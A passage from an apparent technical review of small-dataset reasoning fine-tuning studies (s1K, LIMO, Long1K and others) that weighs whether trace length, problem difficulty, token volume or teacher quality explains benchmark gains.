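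To filter by difficulty, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct attempt every question. They dropped any question that either model solved, which left 24,496. They later fine-tuned the 32B model, so nearly all of its training questions were ones it had got wrong.

For diversity, they sorted the remaining questions into domains such as geometry or number theory. They picked a domain at random, with every domain equally likely, and ranked its questions by the length of Gemini's trace, with the longest at rank 1. They then drew one question with a probability proportional to

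2^(−rank)

and repeated the process until they had 1,000 examples.

This weighting strongly favors long traces. In a domain with many questions, each draw has a 50% chance of picking the question with the longest remaining trace, a 25% chance of picking the next, and a 97% chance of picking one of the top five. Drawn questions are removed from the list, so a dozen draws from a large domain will return roughly its dozen longest traces. Muennighoff and colleagues justify this by treating trace length as a sign of difficulty, since harder problems should take more thinking.

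The researchers took 384 examples directly from sources they considered high in quality, bypassing the random sampling. Problems from the MATH collection still needed a correct solution with more than 5,600 thinking tokens. Even so, responses in the finished set are only moderately longer than those in the pool, probably because small domains ran out of long traces and left only shorter ones to sample.

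### Random, diverse, longest or everything

To test their criteria, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on four other sets: 1,000 examples chosen at random, 1,000 spread evenly over the domains without regard to difficulty, the 1,000 with the longest traces, and the whole pool.

| Training set | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 (−26.7 to −3.3) | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to 2.5) |
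| Diverse 1,000 | 26.7 (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2 (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| Longest 1,000 | 33.3 (−36.7 to 0.0) | 90.4 (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6 (−5.1 to 10.1) |
| All 59,029 | 53.3 (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8 (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to 8.6) |
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |

The brackets give a 95% confidence interval for the difference from s1K in percentage points, calculated by resampling the results 10,000 times. If the whole interval is below zero, the set was probably worse than s1K on that test. The intervals don't account for random variation in training, so a second run on the same 1,000 examples could score differently by an unknown amount.

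The model trained on the longest traces solved five fewer AIME24 problems and 13 fewer MATH500 problems than the s1K model. It answered four more GPQA Diamond questions correctly, but that lead is too small to mean much. The s1K model scores 56.6%, 57.6% or 59.6% on GPQA Diamond depending on budget forcing, a test-time technique that controls how long a model thinks, either by cutting it off at a limit or by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise stop. All the scores in the table use a limit of about 30,000 thinking tokens and no added "Wait". With "Wait" added twice, the s1K model scores 59.6%, the same as the longest-trace model.

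Comparing the 1,000 examples with the longest traces to the 1,000 random examples is a more direct test of length, because neither set went through the difficulty filter or the domain sampling. The longest-trace model solved one fewer problem than the random-set model on each of AIME24 and MATH500, but answered 15 more questions correctly on GPQA Diamond (7.6 percentage points). Muennighoff and colleagues call this a significant boost, although their intervals are for differences from s1K, not for the difference between these two models. Longer traces may have helped with science questions, but they didn't improve the mathematics scores.

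This result is surprising if length or token volume drives the gains. The longest 1,000 examples in the pool contain more thinking tokens than any other 1,000, including s1K, and many more than a random selection, yet training on them did no better overall.

One possible reason is that selecting by length changes the mix of questions, as it did with Alpaca. Some subjects lead to longer traces, and a set drawn mostly from those subjects would be narrower than s1K. That could also explain the GPQA Diamond score, if the long traces came from the sciences.

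Another possible reason is that many of the longest traces are failed attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues saw a related pattern when they resampled their finished model's answers to AIME24 until each fell under a length limit. Accuracy was higher with tighter limits, although the tightest, 3,500 thinking tokens, took an average of 655 tries per answer. They suggest that the model tends to be on the right track from the start in short attempts, and to make mistakes and backtrack in long ones. If Gemini's traces follow the same pattern, the longest 1,000 would include an unusually high share of wrong answers, which no filter removed.

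### What 45 times as many tokens added

Training on the whole pool, which has roughly 45 times as many tokens as s1K, took 394 GPU hours instead of 7. The resulting model solved one more AIME24 problem, one more GPQA Diamond question and one fewer MATH500 problem than the model trained on s1K.

The AIME24 interval runs from −13 to +20 points, so training on the full pool could be better by as many as six problems. The MATH500 interval is only about two points either way, but scores above 93% leave little room for improvement. The fairest reading is that another 58,000 examples, shorter and easier on average, added nothing these tests could detect.

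However, the full pool clearly did better than the random 1,000, so ordinary examples are useful in large numbers. The two sets have the same average difficulty, length and mix of subjects, and differ only in size. Going from 1,000 examples to 59,029 raised the score by 16.6 points on AIME24, 2.2 on MATH500 and 6.1 on GPQA Diamond. Careful selection seems to have given s1K most of the same benefit. Because the average length is the same in both sets, the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of examples, and we can't tell which produced the gain.

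None of these runs removes only s1K's preference for long traces. The s1K sampler strongly favors them, so the set's success can't show that length is unimportant. The diverse 1,000 comes closest to a version without that preference, and it scored no higher on AIME24 than the model did before fine-tuning. But this set was also built without the difficulty filter, so its low score could be due to easy questions, short traces or both. A useful missing comparison would apply the difficulty filter, spread the examples over the domains, and then choose at random within each domain. If that set matched s1K, the preference for long traces would have been unnecessary.

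Muennighoff and colleagues also varied the length of the training text directly by truncating long examples, but this removes the final answers from those examples too.

### The same questions with traces from R1

s1K-1.1 uses the same questions as s1K but replaces Gemini's traces with R1's, which are about twice as long on average. Any difference in results must therefore come from the responses or from chance.

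The size of the improvement depends on the test. The two-problem gain on AIME24 disappears when the original s1 model uses budget forcing, and the s1.1 model card on the project's Hugging Face account (simplescaling) lists both models at 56.7%. On MATH500, it lists 93.0% for s1 and 95.4% for s1.1. The largest difference is on the first of the two 2025 AIME papers, where the score rose from 26.7% to 60.0%. That paper has only 15 problems, so the gain is five problems, but its problems are newer than the questions in s1K.

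R1's traces are better than Gemini's in ways other than length. R1 scores 79.8% on AIME24, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues measured 60.0% for Gemini by typing the problems into its web interface. Their grader also judged 63.0% of R1's solutions correct, compared with 53.6% of Gemini's. A student might learn more from R1 because it explains more, makes fewer mistakes, or uses better methods. To isolate the effect of length, we would need long and short traces from R1 for the same questions, with the same number of correct answers in each set.

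The choice of teacher can matter a great deal. Muennighoff and colleagues list two other models, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, fine-tuned from the same starting model on 17,000 examples each. Bespoke-32B, trained on traces from R1, scores 63.3% on AIME24. Sky-T1, trained on traces from an earlier and weaker reasoning model, scores 43.3%. As with s1K-1.1, the stronger teacher may also have written longer traces, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the teacher's quality from that of trace length.

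### The two versions of LIMO

Ye and colleagues built both versions of LIMO by searching tens of millions of problems for a few hundred very hard ones, then choosing one good solution to each.

For the first version of LIMO, the researchers discarded problems that the small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could solve in a few attempts. They then kept only problems on which much stronger models, including R1, usually failed. The solutions came from textbooks, contests, human experts and several models. The researchers removed solutions with wrong answers and read the rest together to identify what the best ones had in common. They settled on clear organization with more detail at the hard steps, explanations that build up gradually, and "extremely frequent verification steps". Length was not a criterion, but frequent checks make a solution longer.

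The model trained on the first version scored 57.1% on AIME24 and 94.8% on MATH500. *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) separately evaluated the same model and reports 53.3% on AIME24, 93.8% on MATH500 and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, where Ye and colleagues report 66.7%. Ye and colleagues also report 44.6% on the 2025 AIME, which was held after they had built the set.

For the second version, the researchers used only solutions written by reasoning models and replaced the informal reading with a numerical score:

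score = 0.30 × length + 0.20 × checking + 0.25 × tentativeness + 0.25 × connection

The last three terms count words that signal checking (such as "check" and "verify"), tentativeness ("perhaps" and "might") and connection ("therefore" and "since"). Ye and colleagues divided each count by the length of the solution, so a long solution doesn't score higher on these terms just because it has more words. They ranked 2,125 problems by the score of their solutions and kept the top 800.

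Length has the largest single weight, 30%, but its real influence could be greater or smaller. If solutions differ widely in length but only slightly in how often they contain "therefore", length will decide most of the ranking. The score also has no term for whether the reasoning is sound, so a rambling solution full of "perhaps" would score well as long as its final answer was right.

Responses in the second version of LIMO are about 75% longer on average, and AIME24 accuracy rose from 57.1% to 63.3% even though the number of examples fell slightly. Length may not explain the gain, because the problems, the sources of the solutions and the method of choosing between solutions also changed. The gain is equivalent to about two AIME24 problems, although each score averages several attempts per problem (16 for the first version and four for the second), which removes some of the noise.

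### Five levels of solution quality

Ye and colleagues tested the solutions more directly by holding the problems fixed. They took 500 LIMO problems that had several solutions each and sorted the solutions into five levels of quality. Level 5 solutions were well organized, with an explanation of each step and checks of the work. Level 4 solutions had slightly less checking, and level 3 solutions were sometimes missing important steps. Level 2 solutions were often abbreviated, and level 1 solutions were lists of the basic steps with hardly any explanation. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate model on each level.

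Scores rose with every level. The top level scored about 15 points higher than the bottom on AIME24 and about 12 points higher on MATH500. Every level used the same number of examples, so example count can't explain the differences.

Length might explain some of them. Ye and colleagues report how much each fine-tuned model wrote, which should roughly reflect the length of the solutions it learned to imitate. The level 1 and 2 models averaged 230 and 445 tokens per response, while the level 3, 4 and 5 models averaged 4,956, 4,727 and 5,290. The five models therefore form two groups, one that writes short textbook solutions and one that writes long reasoning traces, with a roughly tenfold jump in length between levels 2 and 3.

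The level 3, 4 and 5 models wrote responses of similar length, but the level 4 model scored higher than the level 3 model despite writing slightly less. Some aspect of quality therefore matters once the traces are long. The level 5 model wrote 5,290 tokens in 239 lines, while the level 3 model spread a shorter response over 376 lines. The level 5 model's lines were therefore almost 70% longer, possibly because it explained each step more fully.

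Between levels 2 and 3, length, self-correction and probably the kind of author all change. "Wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" are among the most common words in the level 3 model's responses but aren't in the top ten for levels 1 and 2. The experiment shows that long traces with checking beat short solutions to the same problems, but it doesn't show whether long solutions without checking would do as well.

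Ye and colleagues also varied problem difficulty while keeping R1 as the teacher. Harder problems gave better results, but their traces were also longer.

### From 400 examples to 2,000

In the second version of the LIMO ("less is more") paper, models did better when fine-tuned on more examples. Ye and colleagues used between 400 and 2,000 examples from their pool of 2,125. AIME24 accuracy was 57.5% with 400 examples, 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000.

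The first 400 examples have by far the largest effect. Fine-tuning on them adds 41 points to the model's initial score of 16.5%, compared with 53 points for all 2,000. After the first 400, each doubling of the set adds around five points, with no sign of a plateau. The 2,000-example set includes almost the entire pool, so it must contain most of the solutions whose selection scores were too low for LIMO. The score may be useful for choosing the best 800 examples, but training on the other 1,200 still improved the model.

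When examples have similar lengths, adding more of them increases the number of tokens in roughly the same proportion. The table below compares this experiment with the others to see whether AIME24 scores follow token volume more generally. Several of the ratios are approximate. The token ratios in the LIMO size experiment may be slightly too high, because length counts toward the selection score and the top LIMO solutions are therefore probably longer than the rest.

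| Change in the training set | Examples | Tokens | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K to s1K-1.1 | same | × 2 | 50.0 to 56.7 |
| LIMO, first to second version | 817 to 800 | × 1.7 | 57.1 to 63.3 |
| LIMO, 400 to 800 examples | × 2 | × 2 | 57.5 to 63.3 |
| LIMO, 800 to 2,000 examples | × 2.5 | × 2.5 | 63.3 to 69.6 |
| Random 1,000 to full s1 pool | × 59 | × 59 | 36.7 to 53.3 |
| s1K to full s1 pool | × 59 | × 45 | 50.0 to 53.3 |
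| s1K to longest 1,000 | same | higher | 50.0 to 33.3 |

The comparisons between s1K and s1K-1.1 and among the LIMO sets fit the volume explanation well. Doubling the tokens goes with a gain of about five to eight points, whether the extra tokens come from longer traces or from more examples. If this held everywhere, a developer could ignore the number of examples and count only tokens.

The pattern doesn't hold for the s1 pool. Going from the random 1,000 examples to the full pool involves almost six doublings of the tokens and adds less than three points per doubling. Going from s1K to the full pool adds less than one point per doubling. The longest 1,000 examples have more tokens than s1K but score much lower. More tokens therefore seem to help when the added text is about as good as the existing text, and to help much less when it comes from easier questions or weaker traces. The close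 agreement among the smaller comparisons could also be a coincidence, since each gain is only about two problems.

### The same examples on an older model

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on LIMO. Because the training set was the same, none of its properties can explain a difference between the two fine-tuned models. The original models have the same number of parameters and, according to Ye and colleagues, the same architecture, but the newer one had better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code.

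After fine-tuning on the second version of LIMO, the older model scored 9.2% on AIME24 and the newer one, Qwen2.5, scored 63.3%. With the first version, the scores were 10.0% and 57.1%, and the older model was also 34.4 points behind on MATH500. In each case, both models trained on the same examples with the same number of tokens, so neither long traces nor a particular token volume is enough by itself. Some of the AIME24 gap existed before fine-tuning, but most of it did not, because Qwen2.5 started at 16.5%.

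Ye and colleagues see this result as support for their view that fine-tuning draws out knowledge from pretraining. However, the result would look much the same if the traces were teaching something new, because a student who already knows algebra will learn more from an advanced lesson than one who doesn't. The older model's low score shows that Qwen2.5 had acquired something important in pretraining, which could be the ability to reason at length or only the mathematics needed to learn that ability.

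### Comparing LIMO with sets of 100,000

The most striking claim for LIMO is that it outperforms training sets more than 100 times its size. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on two such sets. NuminaMath-100k is a random selection of 100,000 problems, from Chinese high-school exercises to olympiad questions, with ordinary step-by-step solutions. OpenThoughts-114k has 114,000 examples in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, with reasoning traces from R1. The table gives the results from the first version of the paper, including the average over all ten tests.

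| Training set | AIME24 | MATH500 | Ten-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 79.4 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath-100k | 6.5 | 59.2 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 50.2 | 80.6 | 58.3 |
| LIMO (817) | 57.1 | 94.8 | 72.8 |

Fine-tuning on NuminaMath-100k made the model worse on all ten tests. Its GPQA Diamond score fell from 48.0% to 25.8%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Too few tokens can't be the reason. The first version of LIMO has 5.1 million tokens, and NuminaMath-100k would have fewer only if its solutions averaged less than 51 tokens, or two or three sentences. NuminaMath-100k almost certainly has more examples and tokens than LIMO, but it produced a far weaker model.

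NuminaMath-100k's solutions are much shorter than LIMO's traces, but the experiment on solution quality suggests that length explains only part of its lower score. When Ye and colleagues trained on the briefest solutions to LIMO's own problems, the model scored about 15 points lower on AIME24 than with the best solutions. The model trained on NuminaMath-100k scored 51 points lower than the one trained on LIMO. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as easier problems, less careful selection or the amount of training on short answers. Training on 100,000 brief solutions could teach a model to stop reasoning early on every question, whereas 500 may leave most of its habits intact. Alpaca's short responses seem to have harmed Llama-3-8B's arithmetic in a similar way.

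OpenThoughts-114k is a better test of whether fewer examples can be enough, because its traces are long and come from a strong teacher. R1's traces for the s1K questions averaged about 10,000 tokens. Even if the OpenThoughts traces were only a third as long, the set would have around 380 million tokens, or 75 times as many as the first version of LIMO. LIMO still scored seven points higher on AIME24 and 14 points higher on MATH500.

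The two sets differ in subject and difficulty as well as size. Much of OpenThoughts covers code and science, whereas LIMO consists entirely of mathematics problems hard enough that strong models fail to solve them. Ye and colleagues attribute OpenThoughts' weaker result to "unfocused problem selection". A fairer comparison would use 800 mathematics problems chosen at random from OpenThoughts, or apply LIMO's filters to OpenThoughts.

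There is also reason to doubt the OpenThoughts score itself. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists the 32-billion-parameter OpenThoughts model at 68.0% on AIME24 and 90.6% on MATH500. Those scores are 18 and 10 points higher than the ones Ye and colleagues obtained, though both models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Ye and colleagues' version also did worse than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself on four of the ten tests, including elementary-school mathematics, where it scored 39.0% against 56.7%. That would be odd for a model trained on R1's reasoning. The training settings may not have suited the larger set, or the evaluation may have missed correct answers.

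With the survey's figures, LIMO no longer has a clear lead. OpenThoughts is 11 points ahead of the first version of LIMO on AIME24 and five points ahead on the 2025 AIME, but four points behind on MATH500. It also beats the second version of LIMO on AIME24, 68.0% to 63.3%. The 2,000-example LIMO set scores 69.6%, about the same as OpenThoughts, which has 57 times as many examples. s1K-1.1 about matches OpenThoughts on the 2025 AIME, 50.0% to 49.3%. These figures come from different papers with different evaluation methods, so differences of a few points mean little. They still suggest that a well-chosen small set can come close to a large one with far fewer examples and tokens, which is impressive but a weaker claim than "less is more".

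*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar view by sorting AIME24 questions by difficulty. It finds that the size of the fine-tuning set still matters, despite the results from s1 and LIMO. But on the hardest questions, adding examples eventually stops helping, so the benefit of a larger set also depends on which problems the test contains.

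## Do long traces matter more than hard problems?

Muennighoff et al. and Ye et al. both selected for hard problems and ended up with long traces. Harder problems tend to have longer traces, so Muennighoff et al. used trace length as a measure of difficulty when they sampled s1K. The long traces in these sets may be a side effect if it is the difficulty of the problems that improves a model. But if the length of the traces improves it, developers could look for easier ways to get long traces than collecting hard problems.

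Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models* that trace length matters more than problem difficulty, and that developers can make long traces from easy problems. This would be useful because very long traces are rare. The researchers found that only 7.3% of the examples in LIMO and 2.4% of those behind Sky-T1 have traces of more than 15,000 tokens.

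### How closely does length follow difficulty?

Reasoning models often write more on harder problems. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied how a model's internal state changes as it writes. They found that comparisons between easy and hard problems were misleading unless corrected for length.

A long trace doesn't always mean a hard problem. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that two models' wrong answers to questions from the MATH collection averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while their right answers averaged fewer than 3,000. The paper leaves open whether the models recognized harder questions and thought longer about them, or made more mistakes because they went on for longer. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) says much of the field implicitly assumes a link between length and difficulty, and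 its subtitle calls the correlation "brittle".

A researcher who selects the longest traces will get some hard problems, some failed attempts and some wordy solutions to easy problems. To find out which of these helps, we need experiments that vary difficulty while keeping length fixed, or the reverse.

### Easy problems with long traces

Shen and colleagues ran two experiments of the first kind. In one, they had a language model extract individual mathematical ideas from existing problems and write new problems that each combined four of them. One training set used "long" problems, which have several parts that are each meant to be easy, and the other used "difficult" problems, which ask a single complex question. The two sets had the same number of examples and similar trace lengths.

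Fine-tuning on long problems and fine-tuning on difficult problems produced nearly identical results for both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On AIME24, the 7B model scored 13.3% after training on the long problems and 10% after training on the difficult ones.

The other experiment used existing problems. Each example in the "long" set joined two unrelated easy problems, such as how long 48 blacksmiths need to shoe 60 horses and how many hot dogs are left over after packing 25,197,624 of them in fours. Each example in the "difficult" set was one hard problem, such as finding the angle at which a falling ladder starts to slip. The sets again matched in length and number of examples. The 32B model scored 33.3% on AIME24 with either set, and the 7B model did better with the joined problems.

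Shen and colleagues conclude that length matters more than difficulty, but their experiments didn't vary length, so the results can't show that it caused any improvement. Equal scores at equal length show only that difficulty added nothing measurable in these experiments. Testing the effect of length would also have required a set of the same easy problems with shorter traces.

The AIME24 results are also too imprecise to rule out a benefit from harder problems. The gap between 13.3% and 10% is one problem. Shen and colleagues say that all their results are averages of five trials, but these scores correspond to exactly 4, 3 and 10 problems out of 30, as scores from single runs would. A single run at around 12% has a standard error of up to six points, so the test could have missed a gain or loss of several points from harder problems.

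Both 32B models also improved little. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% for the same model before fine-tuning, so a score of 33.3% is a gain of two problems, compared with seven for s1K. The gain would be five problems using Ye and colleagues' lower starting figure of 16.5%. If neither training set helped the model much, we would expect similar scores whichever property matters.

Another weakness of the first experiment is that its "long" problems may not have been easy. The prompt for writing them requires a solution path that isn't obvious and a "bottleneck" where solvers must stop and think deeply. It also includes a warning against problems that are difficult only because they have more steps. One of the resulting problems is to find the maximum area of a pentagon whose side lengths multiply to 1, which few people would find easy. The two sets may therefore have differed mainly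 in whether a problem had several parts.

The problems about blacksmiths and hot dogs are clearly easier than the one about the ladder, so the second experiment is a better test of difficulty. It is a less convincing test of length, because each joined trace combines solutions to two unrelated problems rather than extending one line of reasoning. A set of joined pairs contains almost the same text as a set with twice as many examples of half the length. If the joined pairs work well, that could be because they contain more tokens, so the result would give little support to the idea that a model needs to see long, unbroken reasoning.

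### Four lengths and a log-linear fit

Shen and colleagues also varied length directly by grouping problems "of the same difficulty" into four sets with traces of about 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens. Each set had 300 examples, and the model was again Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 87.6% with the shortest traces to nearly 93% with the longest, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 56.9% to over 63%.

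They describe the relationship as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of length adds about the same number of points:

accuracy = a + b × log₂(L / 1,500)

These estimates assume that accuracy rises by the same amount each time the mean trace length doubles. On MATH500, accuracy is 87.6% at 1,500 tokens and about 93% at 12,000. That is three doublings, so each adds about 1.8 percentage points, which predicts about 89.4% at 3,000 tokens and 91.2% at 6,000. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy is 56.9% at 1,500 tokens and rises by about 2.0 points per doubling.

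This is a rough fit to the first and last points of a four-point series. It can't hold indefinitely, because it predicts MATH500 scores above 100% beyond about 180,000 tokens. The MATH500 gain is probably real, because it amounts to about 27 problems. The GPQA Diamond gain is about 12 questions, on a test where a score near 60% has a standard error of up to 3.5 points.

A bigger problem is that the number of examples stayed at 300 while their length increased, so the token volume rose eightfold as well, from 0.45 million to 3.6 million. Because T = 300 × L, we can write the same formula in terms of volume:

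accuracy = a + b × log₂(T / 450,000)

The values of a and b are the same, and so are the predictions. No analysis of these four runs can separate the effect of longer traces from the effect of more training text. A fifth set of 2,400 examples with 1,500 tokens each would have helped, because it would have combined the token volume of the set with the longest traces and the trace length of the set with the shortest.

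Shen and colleagues also don't explain how they measured difficulty, so it is unclear how they kept it constant. The prompt they used to extract mathematical ideas refers to a difficulty rating from 1 to 7, apparently assigned by a Qwen model. If they used the same rating here, each level would cover a wide range of problems. Within one level, a problem that takes 12,000 tokens to solve is probably harder than one that takes 1,500, so difficulty may have risen with length. Using several traces of different lengths for the same problem would have avoided this.

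Later reviews differ in how much weight they give these results. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Shen and colleagues for the finding that length matters more than difficulty, but later cautions that many such conclusions are only correlational, since longer traces may also differ in structure, token budget, difficulty or teacher. *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) notes that studies of length have reached conflicting results, and concludes that length alone isn't enough to judge the value of training data.

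### Long1K

Shen and colleagues used the joining method to build Long1K, a training set of 1,000 examples. Of these, 800 are pairs of mathematics problems from OpenThoughts-114k. For each pair, they used linking phrases to join the two questions, the two traces from R1 and the two solutions, aiming for about 32,000 tokens of reasoning. They varied the phrases so that the model wouldn't depend on particular wording. The other 200 examples are single problems from s1K-1.1, which they added to stop the model from overfitting to pairs.

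The 800 pairs total about 26 million tokens. If the 200 single problems have the average length for s1K-1.1, they add another two million. The table uses the scores that Shen and colleagues list to compare the model trained on this set with three others, trained from the same starting model on about a thousand examples each.

| Training set | Token volume | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA Diamond |
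|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 4.7 million | 92.6 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| s1K-1.1 | 10 million | 89.0 | 64.7 | 49.3 | 60.1 |
| LIMO, first version | 5.1 million | 94.8 | 57.1 | 49.3 | 66.7 |
| Long1K | 28 million | 95.6 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 71.1 |

Long1K has the highest scores on three of the four tests. Its GPQA Diamond score is close to the 71.5% that Shen and colleagues list for R1 itself, even though its training set contains only mathematics problems. On MATH500, it leads LIMO by only four problems. The s1.1 model card gives 95.4% on MATH500, compared with 89.0% in the table, and that higher figure would reduce Long1K's lead over s1K-1.1 to one problem.

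Long1K has more than five times as many tokens as LIMO and almost three times as many as s1K-1.1, both of which consist of hard problems. Yet on AIME24 it does worse than LIMO and much worse than s1K-1.1. The order is different on the 2025 AIME. Still, if longer traces could fully replace hard problems, we wouldn't expect Long1K to fall 14 points behind s1K-1.1 on AIME24, one of the hardest tests in the table.

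Long1K is also an odd example of a small dataset. It has 1,800 examples if each problem is counted separately, with 1,600 in its 800 pairs and 200 on their own. Joining examples in groups of 100 would turn a set of 100,000 into one of 1,000, if the model could accept such long inputs, but would barely change the token volume. This is one reason to prefer token volume to the number of examples as a measure of dataset size.

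Finally, the problems in Long1K may not be easy. For a pair to reach 32,000 tokens, its two traces must average about 16,000. Even for the hard questions in s1K, R1's traces averaged only about 10,000 tokens. Shen and colleagues say they picked the problems at random, but if they also kept only pairs near the target length, they would have ended up with problems on which R1 wrote unusually long traces, and many of those problems are probably hard.

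### Harder problems, same teacher

Ye and colleagues obtained what looks like the opposite result when they varied the difficulty of the problems. They built three sets of 500:

- Simple-500 has problems from levels 1 and 2 of the MATH collection, which are the easiest of its five levels.
- Complex-500 has problems from levels 3 to 5.
- Advanced-500 has problems from past AIME contests.

R1 generated all the solutions, and the student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Changing the training problems raised AIME24 accuracy by 16 points, to 51.5% with Advanced-500. That is nearly five of the test's 30 problems, a much larger effect than any difference in Shen and colleagues' matched comparisons.

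Part of this gain could come from familiarity, since Advanced-500 and AIME24 both consist of AIME problems. But the benefit isn't limited to one style of question. Advanced-500 also gave the best result on MATH500, at 91.2%, even though the other two sets came from the same collection as that test.

Trace length is a more serious alternative explanation. Ye and colleagues tested several models on the three problem sets, and accuracy fell from the simple problems to the advanced ones while the average length of correct solutions rose. R1's solutions almost certainly got longer too, so difficulty, length and token volume increased together.

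In the comparisons between s1K and s1K-1.1 and among the LIMO sets, doubling the number of tokens went with a gain of about five to eight points on AIME24. At that rate, length alone would explain the whole 16-point gain after two or three doublings, meaning that R1's solutions to AIME problems would have to be four to eight times as long as its solutions to level 1 and 2 problems. That seems possible, so the experiment doesn't show that difficulty matters once length is fixed.

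Shen and colleagues found no benefit from difficulty when length was fixed, and Ye and colleagues found a large benefit when it wasn't, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Their results are consistent with hard problems helping because of their long traces, but also with Shen and colleagues' experiments being too noisy to detect the effect of difficulty.

### Changing one factor at a time

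The cleanest experiments come from a group at Nvidia. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 50 examples at a time. They had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview solve each of 50 competition problems 512 times, which gave them enough solutions to vary problem difficulty and trace length independently.

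To vary difficulty, they sorted the problems by how often QwQ solved them and took ten hard ones (solved less than 30% of the time), ten medium ones and ten easy ones (solved more than 70% of the time), with five correct solutions to each. The solutions in each of the three sets averaged between 3,300 and 3,900 tokens. To vary length, they built four sets with progressively longer solutions, each containing all 50 problems and one correct solution per problem.

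Their test has 256 problems from the AIME and another American contest, the HMMT, so it is much less noisy than AIME24. The model attempted each problem 64 times. The table gives the model's average accuracy over those attempts and its accuracy when its most common answer to each problem is taken as final.

| Training set (50 examples each) | Mean length | Average accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
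| Hard problems | 3,334 | 19.4 | 35.9 |
| Medium problems | 3,822 | 21.0 | 34.4 |
| Easy problems | 3,320 | 21.2 | 31.6 |
| Same problems, 2K solutions | 2,421 | 19.7 | 27.0 |
| Same problems, 4K solutions | 4,008 | 21.8 | 34.0 |
| Same problems, 6K solutions | 6,049 | 23.3 | 34.8 |
| Same problems, 8K solutions | 7,898 | 22.3 | 37.1 |

Difficulty made no consistent difference. The easy problems gave slightly better average accuracy, but the hard ones did better under majority voting. Du and colleagues conclude that difficulty alone doesn't significantly affect how well the model learns to reason, which supports Shen and colleagues.

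Longer solutions helped only a little. Average accuracy rose by 3.6 points between the 2K and 6K sets and then fell by one point. Majority-vote accuracy rose by ten points overall, seven of them between the 2K and 4K sets.

Du and colleagues trained several other models on 50 traces of 3,300 to 3,800 tokens, and the spread in their scores suggests how much results vary for reasons other than length. Including the difficulty sets, these models ranged from 18.7% to 21.2% in average accuracy and from 31.6% to 35.9% under majority voting. Under majority voting, the 2K set is clearly below that range, and only the 8K set is above it. In average accuracy, the 2K set is within the range and the three longer ones are slightly above it. Traces of around 2,400 tokens were probably too short, and going beyond 4,000 may help a little more.

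This is better evidence for length than Shen and colleagues' series, because the problems and the teacher stayed the same and every solution was correct. But token volume still changed, from about 0.12 million to 0.39 million. The comparison also depends on how the researchers obtained solutions of each length. A long solution may contain more checking or more wrong turns than a short one, which could matter more than the length.

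Matching the lengths also made the difficulty comparison somewhat artificial. If QwQ usually writes more on hard problems, its 3,000-token solutions to those problems are unusually short. A hard problem with a typical, longer trace might be more useful than the table suggests, though we couldn't tell whether the difficulty or the length was responsible.

Du and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed who wrote the solutions. They asked volunteers with experience in competition mathematics to solve the same 50 problems and write down their thinking in detail. The volunteers revised their solutions three times to make them more like a reasoning model's, adding false starts and simpler special cases. The solutions averaged between 2,700 and 3,200 tokens across versions, nearly as long as QwQ's. Training on them never raised the model's average accuracy above 5.5%, compared with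 19.3% after training on a set of 50 QwQ solutions that averaged 3,444 tokens.

They also prompted a model without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to think aloud about the 50 problems. This produced 4,953 correct solutions averaging 1,214 tokens each, or about six million in total. That is 35 times the volume of the 50 QwQ solutions, but the model trained on the 4,953 solutions scored only 11.5%.

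All three sets used the same problems, so difficulty can't explain either result. The volunteers' solutions failed even though they were roughly the right length, and the prompted solutions failed despite having a large number of tokens. Du and colleagues think that the volunteers' different writing styles may have made their solutions harder to learn from, and that the structure of QwQ's traces is what matters. They don't isolate the effect of structure, but it appears to be larger than the effect of difficulty or length within the range they tested.

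Du and colleagues also found that their model did just as well when trained on 50 incorrect QwQ solutions (21.2%) as on 50 correct ones (19.3%). Wrong answers may therefore do little harm, at least in traces of about 3,300 tokens. This makes them a less likely explanation for the poor mathematics scores after training on the longest 1,000 examples from the s1 pool.

### Selecting by length or by difficulty from a large pool

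With 50 examples, small effects are hard to see. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Select2Reason*, compared length and difficulty on a larger scale. Their pool was about 196,000 mathematics problems with correct solutions by R1, and they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 10% of it at a time. One set had the longest traces. Another had the hardest problems, according to a language model that they had trained to predict whether a question would be difficult. A third used a weighted combination of the two rankings:

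combined rank = w × difficulty rank + (1 − w) × length rank

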